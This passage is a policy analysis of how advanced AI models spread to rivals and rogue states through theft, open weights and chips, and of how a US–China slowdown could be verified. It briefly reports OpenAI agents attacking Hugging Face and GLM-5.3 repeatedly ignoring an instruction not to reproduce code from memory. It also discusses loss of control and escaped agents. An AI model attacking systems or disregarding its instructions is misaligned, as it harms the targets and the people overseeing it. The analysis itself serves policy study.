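Stealing a model's weights would eliminate the lag. The thief gets the model itself, possibly before its release, and can run it without the developer's monitoring. A race makes the weights more valuable to steal, and a company in a hurry may neglect security. But fear of a rival makes companies and governments spend more on protection. Better protection was one purpose of Anthropic's pretraining delay.

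A government that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret, both to hide the theft and to preserve its advantage. Theft by China would therefore give the model to one more very capable state, while a Chinese company that publishes a model gives a somewhat weaker one to everybody. Theft matters more for the balance of power between the two countries, and publication matters more for proliferation to rogue states and criminals.

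Someone who uses a false name or a stolen account to reach a hosted model gets less than someone who steals its weights, because they can use the model, and perhaps distil it, only until the company notices. Rivalry encourages stricter checks on customers. The bluntest such measure was the suspension in June 2026 of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models. A restriction by nationality also shuts out legitimate customers, and it does nothing about models that people have already downloaded. It might even encourage developers to publish weights, because customers who fear losing access have a reason to choose an open model. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that the provider cannot change or withdraw them.

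### Chips and independent development

Chips spread advanced AI less directly, by letting Chinese companies train models that they may then publish. American chip controls limit this training. In late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The change may have slowed Zhipu, which published the most capable open hacking model of the summer. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its releases because of the new rules, and estimates that Chinese models, many of them open, could fall as much as nine months behind.

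The longer-term effect is less certain. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which America can't withhold. For now Huawei makes too few to replace American chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If China eventually makes enough chips to export them, the race will have created a second supplier for countries that America refuses to sell to.

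Independent development is the hardest route to block. Zhipu says that it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that the hacking skills came from further training on longer and more varied tasks. If so, perfect security at Anthropic would not have kept Zhipu from developing them. A race speeds up such work because each side funds abilities it might not otherwise have developed. Competitors also learn what is possible from an impressive American model. Anthropic quotes a Chinese analyst who compared Mythos Preview to a Gatling gun and China's own tools to swords. The Standard reports that within months, both Zhipu and the Chinese security company 360 were presenting products as answers to Mythos.

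### Is open release a danger or a safeguard?

Supporters of open release can point to July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Open weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings, let organisations use the model on confidential data without sending it to another company, and make it harder for one country or company to monopolise AI.

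Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This finding doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model.

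*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that the model strengthened both sides' arguments. Zhipu published the model's test scores and had security partners examine it before release, but the company's restrictions were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. American policy does not yet account for this difference. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly covers some closed models and no open ones.

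Much of the disagreement is about how fast defenders can act. If they can repair a flaw before attackers exploit it, they gain from having the same tools as the attackers. For hospitals and other organisations that update slowly, a published model is more likely to help the attacker. Software companies can distribute a fix to millions of computers, but there may be no equivalent for a biological weapon, so the case for openness in cybersecurity doesn't automatically extend to models that could help someone make one.

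Publishing a model also increases the number of people who have to keep it under control. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to get the right answer. Closed models break rules too, but their developers can correct or withdraw them. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone switch to it.

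### What a slowdown would change

A slowdown would mean fewer new capabilities to leak, but it could also give others time to catch up. A made-up example shows how these effects combine. Suppose the best closed models are American, the best open models are Chinese and six months behind, and both improve by one step a month. The table shows where they would be after a year, in steps above today's best closed model. The last column gives the warning time, which is how much earlier closed models reached the level open models have at the end of that year.

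| | Best closed model | Best open model | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 | 6 | 6 months |
| US halves its speed, China is unaffected | 6 | 6 | none |
| US halves its speed, half of China's progress depends on America's | 6 | 3 | 6 months |
| Both halve their speed | 6 | 0 | 12 months |

If China makes all its progress independently, an American slowdown doesn't change how capable open models become. Defenders lose their head start, even though attackers gain nothing. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, the slowdown also slows open models, and defenders keep the same head start. The dispute over this copying, known as distillation, therefore matters for proliferation as well as for the size of America's lead.

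A joint slowdown does best in this example because it delays new capabilities and doubles the warning time. This assumes that no third country overtakes the open Chinese models in the meantime and that Chinese companies keep publishing as before, although recent moves towards closed models suggest they might publish less.

A slowdown would not remove the models people have already downloaded, and those will get easier to use. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which makes it too large for most home computers, but smaller models with similar hacking skills could follow even if nobody trained a better frontier model.

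## What changes if rogue states obtain advanced models

Almost any government could find the hardware to run GLM-5.3. That includes governments that others call rogue states, such as North Korea and Iran.

No treaty defines "rogue state", and the label's use shifts with politics. In August 2026 President Trump cut back military exercises with South Korea and called North Korea "unthreatening and respectful", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026*. The institute's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* reports that four days later he said Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but that the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un "will be fine as long as we have a smart president". By Trump's count, Kim has 57 warheads. The usual criteria, heavy sanctions and violations of weapons or cyber norms, would also cover Russia. Security companies regularly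 accuse groups linked to China of hacking too, which makes it harder to treat China as a partner in keeping AI from rogue states.

### What North Korean and Iranian operators have done

North Korean operators have mostly used AI to do familiar work faster. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude for fake credentials and coding to get remote jobs at large American technology companies, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans*. A month later the South Korean security company Genians described a malicious email from Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. The email included a probably AI-generated picture of a military identity card, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025).

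Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a more ambitious effort by another North Korean group, APT45, which sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. But the first attackers Google caught with an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw were criminals, not a government.

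In August 2026 Genians reported that Kimsuky had begun running AI models on its own servers. Genians found no evidence that the group had trained its own language model, according to The Hacker News' *Kimsuky Builds Offline AI Stack to Boost Phishing and Automate Malware Development* (2026), although Korean press coverage said it had built one. The group had assembled existing tools and was still learning to use them.

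In *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the blogger cyberwarrior76 calls this move "an adaptation rather than a breakthrough". After reviewing 30 months of reports by Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others, the blogger concludes that AI has made North Korean operations faster, more numerous and easier for less skilled people, but has not given the country an ability it could not otherwise get. That is probably right about the past, but nearly all the evidence predates August 2026, when Zhipu published a model that could write exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

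There is less evidence on Iran. Google (2025) listed it among the states whose hackers had tried to use AI for tasks ranging from scouting targets to stealing data. Google's 2026 report adds that propagandists from Iran, Russia, China and Saudi Arabia use AI to help produce political material, but that it has not given any of them a breakthrough.

AI companies mainly see misuse of their own services. The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* notes that running models on its own machines keeps Kimsuky's work hidden from these companies. The public record of misuse may therefore become less complete as the models that such groups can download improve.

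### What a better model would and would not give them

A state that obtains a model still needs enough hardware to run many copies of it. At one byte each, GLM-5.3's 320 billion weights take up 320 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with several high-end AI chips. If such a server could run 20 agents at once, a made-up figure, a group as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face, with nearly 700 agents, would need 35 servers. North Korea could plausibly smuggle in that many, or rent them under a false name. The 100 million AI geniuses that Amodei imagines would need five million servers. A stolen model could therefore give North Korea a large team of hackers, while the United States could use the same model to run a workforce bigger than most countries'.

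Of the ways North Korea could misuse an advanced model, hacking to steal money or data requires the fewest resources it doesn't already have. It has skilled hackers, and they can cheaply try again after a failure. At AISI's figure of $1.19 for a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $100,000 would pay for about 84,000 attempts, though many would fail. Successful thefts could pay for more computing power.

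To build a biological weapon, a government with an advanced model would still need a laboratory, materials and people who can carry out experiments. Each failure could set the work back by weeks or infect its staff. States are more likely than terrorists to have the staff and equipment already, so good advice from a model might help them more. But an epidemic could also reach a state's own population, and others could attack its territory in retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could help states or non-state groups invent new biological weapons. The documented cases from North Korea and Iran involve hacking, fraud and propaganda, so they are weak evidence for or against this danger.

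North Korea is far more likely to download or steal an advanced model than to train one. A South Korean institute found that the country is making progress in AI despite restrictions on chips, according to the Human Rights Foundation. But even Chinese companies with tens of billions of dollars to spend struggle to get enough computing power for frontier AI work.

Barring these states from hosted models makes their access less reliable and easier to cut off, but does not prevent it. Google found that attackers now use professional middlemen and automated sign-ups to get anonymous premium accounts.

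### Deterrence when nobody knows who attacked

A threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the attacker expects its victim to identify it. Suppose a government would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation. It will hold back if it thinks the chance of being identified is above 20%. A country already under heavy sanctions might lose only 20 from additional punishment, so the chance would have to be above 50% to deter it. This may be part of the reason North Korean hackers continue their attacks even though security companies keep identifying them.

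Investigators can still identify groups that use AI. According to The Korea Daily, Genians linked the fake identity card to Kimsuky through malware, infrastructure, choice of targets, language and past behaviour. AI could remove some of these clues, such as clumsy Korean or a programmer's habits, but it can also leave new ones. Google recognised the criminals' exploit as AI-made partly because its code looked like a textbook example, although this did not reveal who had written it.

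The larger problem for the United States and China is that an attack's sophistication would no longer narrow down the suspects. Suppose China carries out nine of every 10 attacks that can breach a well-defended American laboratory. If other parties gain the same ability and carry out nine more, China's share falls to nine in 19, or 47%. America would have less reason to blame China for any particular attack, and China would have less reason to fear retaliation.

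America might also blame China for an attack by somebody else. This risk is especially important for MAIM, the theory of deterrence by sabotage, because if a third party damaged an American data centre, Washington could conclude that Beijing had begun attacking its AI projects. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent had already compromised its systems through hidden cyberattacks, and that deception by third parties could add to the confusion. The planned US–China incident channel would let Beijing deny responsibility quickly, but the denial would be weak evidence because a guilty government would also deny it.

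### More parties that could lose control

If each developer has an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of its AI, the yearly chance that at least one does is about 2% with two developers and about 9.6% with ten. This calculation overstates the risk North Korea would add, because its models would be weaker than the best American ones, it could run fewer copies, and defenders would have stronger AI to help them contain an escaped agent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable AI creates danger, so a developer behind the leader would add none.

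The exception is theft of a frontier model. A government that stole one might remove its safeguards, and would not have the developer's monitoring tools or the staff who understood the model's faults. It might therefore be unable to control a model that the developer could barely control.

An ordinary model that helps decide when to launch nuclear weapons would be especially dangerous if it were published. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems. If North Korea used a published model to help make launch decisions, anyone else could download it and search for inputs that fool it.

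### Would the two powers keep others out together?

These dangers threaten both the United States and China. The closest precedent for rivals acting against a shared threat of this kind is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union promoted and enforced during the Cold War.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty combined a grand bargain, in which countries gave up the bomb willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, with a cartel, in which the superpowers forced everyone else to go without. Scholars had previously offered these as separate explanations. A few states wanted the bomb whatever others did, so somebody had to coerce them, but the superpowers could do this only because most states complied willingly. For example, if coercing one state takes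 10 units of resources and each superpower will commit up to 30, together they can coerce at most six states. Acting together shared the burden and also protected each superpower from a rival that might let its own allies cheat.

More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, though North Korea is an obvious failure. The US also sometimes put its rivalry with the Soviet Union ahead of preventing proliferation. Reviewing this research in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Hal Brands quotes President Carter's defence secretary as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

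Historians disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. Coe and Vaynman argue that both had learned that allies such as France and China became harder to manage once they had nuclear weapons. Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in Maddux's forum, gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear West Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike America, which made both sides want stability. Neither explanation applies neatly to AI. China and America do not yet have hard-to-manage allies with their own frontier models, and neither country can be sure how vulnerable it is to the other's AI.

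Rivalry between the US and China may also make it harder for them to enforce limits on the spread of advanced models. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exploited the Cold War rivalry to escape pressure, and that the US enforced the treaty more firmly once it was the only superpower. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* finds that suppliers of nuclear technology limit its spread when they form a cartel, and that competition between great powers makes such a cartel harder to maintain.

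Model weights are much harder to control than fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Fissile material takes large plants to produce, inspectors can weigh it, and stealing it reduces the owner's stock. A thief can copy weights onto a few drives and leave the originals in place. The main advantage for those trying to control weights is that models go out of date. Uranium stolen in 1970 would still be dangerous, but a model stolen today might matter much less in two years, when defenders have better ones. Delaying the spread of AI is therefore more useful than it might seem.

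AI chips are like fissile material in that they are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and nobody can run millions of agents without them. America and China could agree to stop North Korea from getting large numbers of them. But America also restricts chip sales to China, so it would be asking China to help enforce a kind of control that China itself is under.

A grand bargain would also need to offer other countries something, such as cheap access to hosted models, which the two powers could withdraw from a country that cheated. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing and for the United Nations to consider a body resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Neither America nor China signed, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). As the title suggests,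 countries that want rules for everyone may resist an arrangement controlled by only two.

### What the two governments have said

American officials named non-state groups as a shared concern several times in 2026. After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure such groups "don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed only a dialogue on AI (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). In September Bessent said future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Beijing replied that dialogue would promote "AI for good and for all" and that the UN should have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

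At the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent announced an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's state news agency quoted President Xi on preventing "security risks associated with AI" and keeping it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Again, neither account named a third country. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump spoke at the summit of a mutual interest in Iran not having a nuclear weapon, but that remark was not about AI.

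So far, therefore, it is mostly the US that claims the two countries share an interest in keeping AI from others. China may privately agree, since terrorists and criminals could attack Chinese hospitals and banks too. But North Korea is China's treaty ally, so Beijing has reasons not to describe it as a threat. China has also been promising to share AI more widely. At a recent summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Iran, Xi proposed a community for open-source AI and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If Iran could use the platform, it might get computing power as well as models.

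The two governments could also easily misunderstand each other, because many of the best models that a rogue state can download are Chinese. An American request to keep AI away from rogue states is therefore partly a request that Chinese companies stop publishing models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see pressure over open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its companies, and they add that the US government encourages its own companies to publish models. China's proposed export ban on dangerous hacking tools may be a better sign of a common interest than anything either side has said at a summit, because China proposed it for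 its own reasons.

### How long a deal between two countries could last

A slowdown that covers only America and China becomes harder to maintain as a third party gets close to their level. Suppose a third party is 18 months behind when the two countries pause. It would catch up in 18 months at the speed they had been going, or in 36 months at half that speed. If the two countries slow down without stopping, the gap closes only at the difference between its speed and theirs. The table shows how long catching up would take, with speeds given as shares of the frontier's speed before the deal.

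| Third party's speed | US and China pause | US and China go at quarter speed | US and China go at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Half | 36 months | 72 months | never |
| Quarter | 72 months | never | never |

The two countries would probably want to end the deal before the third party caught up. If they insisted on staying six months ahead, the pause would last 12 months against a third party at full speed and 24 months against one at half speed.

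North Korea is unlikely to set this deadline. It can download models four to seven months behind the frontier, but it probably can't build better ones. If the deal also stopped Chinese companies from improving the models they publish, North Korea could download better ones only if a developer elsewhere published them. The deadline therefore depends on the most capable developer outside the deal, which could easily be a company in a friendly country.

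That developer's speed would depend heavily on how much it had been copying. Suppose it covers the first 12 months of the gap at full speed by learning from American and Chinese models, and the last six at quarter speed through its own research. It would take 36 months to close the gap, rather than the 18 months its early progress suggested.

A rogue state with an advanced model would also need chips and researchers, and a pause could make both easier to get. American and Chinese companies would want to rent out their idle computing power, and frustrated researchers might move abroad. A deal that ignored these risks would not last as long. Better algorithms would also speed up the rogue state's progress. If a developer started at a quarter of the leaders' earlier speed and doubled its speed every year, it would close an 18-month gap with the paused leaders in 33 months, rather than the 72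 it would take at constant speed.

A government might also help an ally obtain advanced models. North Korea is sending troops and missiles to support Russia's war in Ukraine, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 11, 2026* (2026) says this could give North Korea new opportunities to benefit from the partnership. The benefits might include chips or technical help, though there is no public evidence of a deal over AI.

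A rogue state could get an advanced model immediately by stealing one, however slow its own AI development. A pause in frontier development would make theft more attractive, because a stolen model would stay at the frontier for as long as the pause lasted, and thieves would have longer to steal it.

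## What a negotiated slowdown would require

A slowdown agreed between the United States and China would last only if it met four conditions. Both governments would have to prefer a joint slowdown to a race, expect no gain from cheating, be able to detect the other's cheating in time to respond, and accept the balance of power that the deal left them with.

When one condition isn't met, the others matter more. For example, a government that thinks the deal leaves it permanently weaker has more reason to cheat, so inspectors have to detect cheating sooner.

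### When restraint is stable

Roussel and colleagues ask when a country would hold back out of self-interest, with no treaty to make it. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Pausing here means taking every precaution, so a country that pauses can still win, and its AI will then certainly be safe. Racing makes a country faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. The result depends on four variables:

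- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that losing safely is worth nothing;
- the cost of a loss of control, where 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good;
- uncertainty, or how easily the laggard can win despite being behind.

Roussel and colleagues describe the last variable as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but in their formulas somebody always does.

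There are four possible cases: both countries race, both pause, either of those outcomes can be stable (as in the stag hunt), or the leader pauses while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The table shows the results of their formulas when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.2.

| Cost of a loss of control | Countries level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
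| below 0.70 | both race | both race |
| 0.70 to 0.76 | both race | leader pauses, laggard races |
| 0.76 to 1.57 | both race or both pause | leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.57 to 2.16 | both race or both pause | both pause |
| above 2.16 | both pause | both pause |

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the harm from a loss of control is 1. If both race, the leader has a 73% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If the leader pauses alone, its chance of winning drops to 56%, but the risk of catastrophe drops to about 7%, because only the laggard's AI could cause one. The leader prefers to pause. The laggard's chance of winning is then 44% if it races and 27% if it pauses too, so it keeps racing. An America that feared a loss of control could therefore choose to pause alone, knowing that China would use the pause to improve its own chance of winning.

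In this example, the laggard would join the pause if losing were less bad. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, both countries pause.

Roussel and colleagues assumed the 15% figure, basing it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A higher figure could favour racing as well as caution. At 30%, two evenly matched countries could sustain a joint pause once the harm from a loss of control exceeded 0.29, but they could also stay stuck in a race until it exceeded 3.06. This is because skipping precautions makes development faster in the model, so a more dangerous race is also a faster one.

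The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Its co-authors include Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Leonard Dung, who co-wrote the earlier papers against racing. Readers can check the algebra, so these ties matter more for the paper's claim that governments increasingly fear a loss of control. The evidence for that claim consists of open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes from 2023 to 2025. Most of it concerns Western researchers, voters and governments, and President Trump has since rejected a slowdown.

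In that model, each country chooses once and cannot react to the other, whereas the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time. The companies race if getting ahead of safety knowledge carries little danger and pace themselves if it carries a lot. At intermediate levels of danger, they could do either.

Suppose two companies are level with each other and with safety knowledge, which advances half as fast as the companies do at full speed. If both go at full speed, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 5% a year and there is no danger. Both therefore do better by keeping pace if racing carries more than about a 5% annual risk of disaster. They could still end up racing when the risk is in a middle range, because each may expect the other to race.

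Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing easier to sustain. But racing can persist even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI. If AI is already ahead of safety knowledge, a pause does not immediately remove the danger.

Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. If new models stay hidden for six months, a company that breaks an understanding to slow down can gain up to six months of progress on a rival that has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model creates no danger until its developer deploys it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased models suggests that secrecy is worse than they assume.

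Governments might behave differently from companies. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the players cared about the harm a disaster did to everyone else, as a government presumably would. But a government might also fear permanent defeat, which cannot happen in their model because the race has no finish line.

### When cheating pays

Two governments could both prefer a slowdown and still be tempted to break it secretly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of AI chips that can prove how they are being used, set out a simple test. They assume that once one side catches the other cheating, both abandon the deal and race. Cheating does not pay if:

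value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning < value of the deal

Suppose a country values the deal at 1, winning the race at 2, and losing or a catastrophe at 0, and the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If cheating gives the country a 50% chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, the expected value of cheating is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so it does better to comply. If that chance is 80%, the expected value rises to 1.28 and it does better to cheat. The break-even point is 62.5%, so inspectors have to catch a cheater before its head start raises its chance of winning above that level, though not necessarily immediately.

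Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. A country would then comply unless cheating gave it about a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%.

If a race is dangerous enough, even a country sure to win it would comply with a slowdown agreement. Aarne and Petrie write that this happens when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning, but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 minus that fraction. If winning is worth 1.5, the threshold is 33%, not 67%.

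A larger problem is that they treat losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. They admit that this is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that correcting it could make cheating more tempting. In the example above, valuing a loss at 0.5 removes the whole safety margin. A cheater who wins half the time can then expect exactly 1.0, the same as from complying, so any head start would make cheating worthwhile.

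This seems to conflict with Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a milder defeat makes restraint easier. But in that model, one country still wins when both pause, so a milder defeat makes pausing more attractive to the likely loser. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a milder defeat helps a country only if it or its rival abandons the deal. An American promise to respect China's independence and share the benefits of AI would therefore help a deal most if China would lose those guarantees by cheating.

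Both countries have to prefer keeping the deal to breaking it, and this may be harder to achieve for one than for the other. America has several times as much computing power as China, so if it broke the deal, it might have an 80% chance of winning the race that followed, even if China noticed at once. Better inspection would not remove that temptation, because America's advantage does not depend on surprise. The deal would have to be worth more to America or stop it from quickly turning its chips back to training.

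### How each side could check

Most verification plans start with chips because the chips are expensive, few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes finding existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would then check whether each data centre was training new models or only running old ones. At first they would need continuing physical access to the chips.

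Aarne and Petrie want the chips to do more of this work. A tamper-resistant security processor attached to each AI chip would report what the chip had been doing, or block anything the agreement banned. Neither country would trust a processor that only the other had made, so each might supply one, and the chip would lock unless their outputs matched.

To catch tampering at the factory, inspectors could take apart a random one in every 1,000 devices. If a government slipped in 1,000 altered chips, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, but with 100 the chance would be only about 10%. Sampling is therefore fairly good at catching secret training of a large model, which takes many chips. It is poor protection against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to extract a model.

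If chips only report how they are used, a cheater may be caught quickly, but both sides still have huge amounts of unrestricted computing power and could be racing again within days. Chips that block prohibited uses make cheating harder to start. But a government that found a flaw in the locks could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, and might gain a very large advantage.

Progress in algorithms is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a secret project would need only a ninth as many chips. They would therefore restrict research too, and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But interviews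 are a much weaker check than counting hardware, since researchers can take ideas with them when they leave work.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a more general obstacle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also threaten the inspected country's security by revealing information that would help an attacker. If so, two countries that would both gain from a deal may be unable to sign one, because inspections limited enough to be safe would let cheating go undetected.

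This trade-off could be severe for AI. An inspector inside a data centre might learn about weapons research, steal a model's weights or work out where a bomb would do the most damage. The last would be especially useful to a government that relied on the threat of sabotage to deter its rival. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. An agreement is possible only if both sides will tolerate enough inspection to deter cheating. Chips that report only whether their owner has broken a rule could help deter cheating and make verification easier to tolerate, but somebody would still have to inspect the secret military sites where cheating is most likely.

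Much of the equipment needed to verify a slowdown does not exist yet. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that AI Futures Project's own assessment of verification lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Friedman adds that no verification system would remove the need for trust, because the two governments would still have to rely on each other's initial declarations of computing power, on inspectors, and on whoever settled disputes about ambiguous evidence.

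### What people have proposed

The main proposals differ in what they would slow down, and so in what inspectors would need to see. A quick interim deal is included for comparison.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Intended length | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | large training runs and research towards superintelligence | possibly decades | chip tracking, inspectors, interviews |
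| *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project) | runaway intelligence explosions | until 2040 | declarations and monitoring of about 99% of AI compute |
| Quick interim deal | the largest new training runs | months, renewable | intelligence and declared data centres |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei) | the speed of progress, without a halt | a year or two of extra time | outside evaluators inside companies |

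The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the strictest proposal. The institute thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced the treaty, starting with transparency measures and moving to the full ban in stages.

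The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to reach the lower one. The rule would prevent small groups from training frontier models in secret, but not from training smaller ones without approval. It also would not stop them from running models they had already downloaded.

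AI Futures Project describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan as a verified deal followed by a cautious decade of solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the scenario, the plan depends on the two countries regulating AI jointly. Fudenberg and Koh note that it also relies on the threat of destroying a cheater's data centres, so it would keep some of the dangers of deterrence by sabotage.

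Even if a deal covered 99% of AI compute, the remaining 1% could matter. If America had nine times as much compute as China and nobody else had any, 1% of the total would equal a tenth of China's compute. Better algorithms would make that hidden share more dangerous each year. One reader of the announcement argued that once both governments knew of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it in secret. The deal would then depend on both governments being too afraid of losing control to do so.

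Some critics think Plan A should restrict the spread of ideas more tightly, for example by banning researchers from publishing their discoveries. One of its authors replied that such limits would probably make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was, but said he was open to them if there were political will. He also said that a longer halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, might be better than Plan A.

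A quick interim deal would need much less inspection. Suppose the two governments agreed to start no record-breaking training runs for three months. A cheater could gain at most about three months of progress before the deal expired. If that raised its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, cheating would be worth 0.96 in the earlier example, slightly less than complying. Such a deal could hold with little more than spying and lists of declared sites. But it would leave time for very little safety work, and both countries would be tempted to spend the three months preparing to race ahead once it ended. It would mainly give negotiators time to work out a better deal and show each government whether the other kept its word.

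Amodei asks for the least, as he says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He would first have companies admit outside evaluators, then have democracies agree on common limits, and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he briefly raised a global pause but called agreement "unlikely". In his second essay, Amodei still opposed a pause but proposed speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

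The evaluators he wants would have much the same access as employees, like the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could then see algorithms and training methods that nobody can learn about by counting chips. Because verification trades off against security, this kind of access is also the hardest to give a foreign rival. American evaluators inside American companies would reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted the evaluators.

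### Who would keep the lead

A common objection is that no deal could satisfy both countries, because America would not give up its lead and China would not agree to stay behind. Whether this is right depends partly on what the deal limits.

If both countries halved their speed, the difference in ability between their best models would stay the same, but an eight-month American lead would take 16 months to close. If both had to stop at the same level of ability, China would reach that level and the lead would disappear. Both countries might object to the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that it would give up America's technological lead. But if American companies could keep running their existing large models, a ban on new training would stop China from building equivalents, unless the two countries shared or retired those models.

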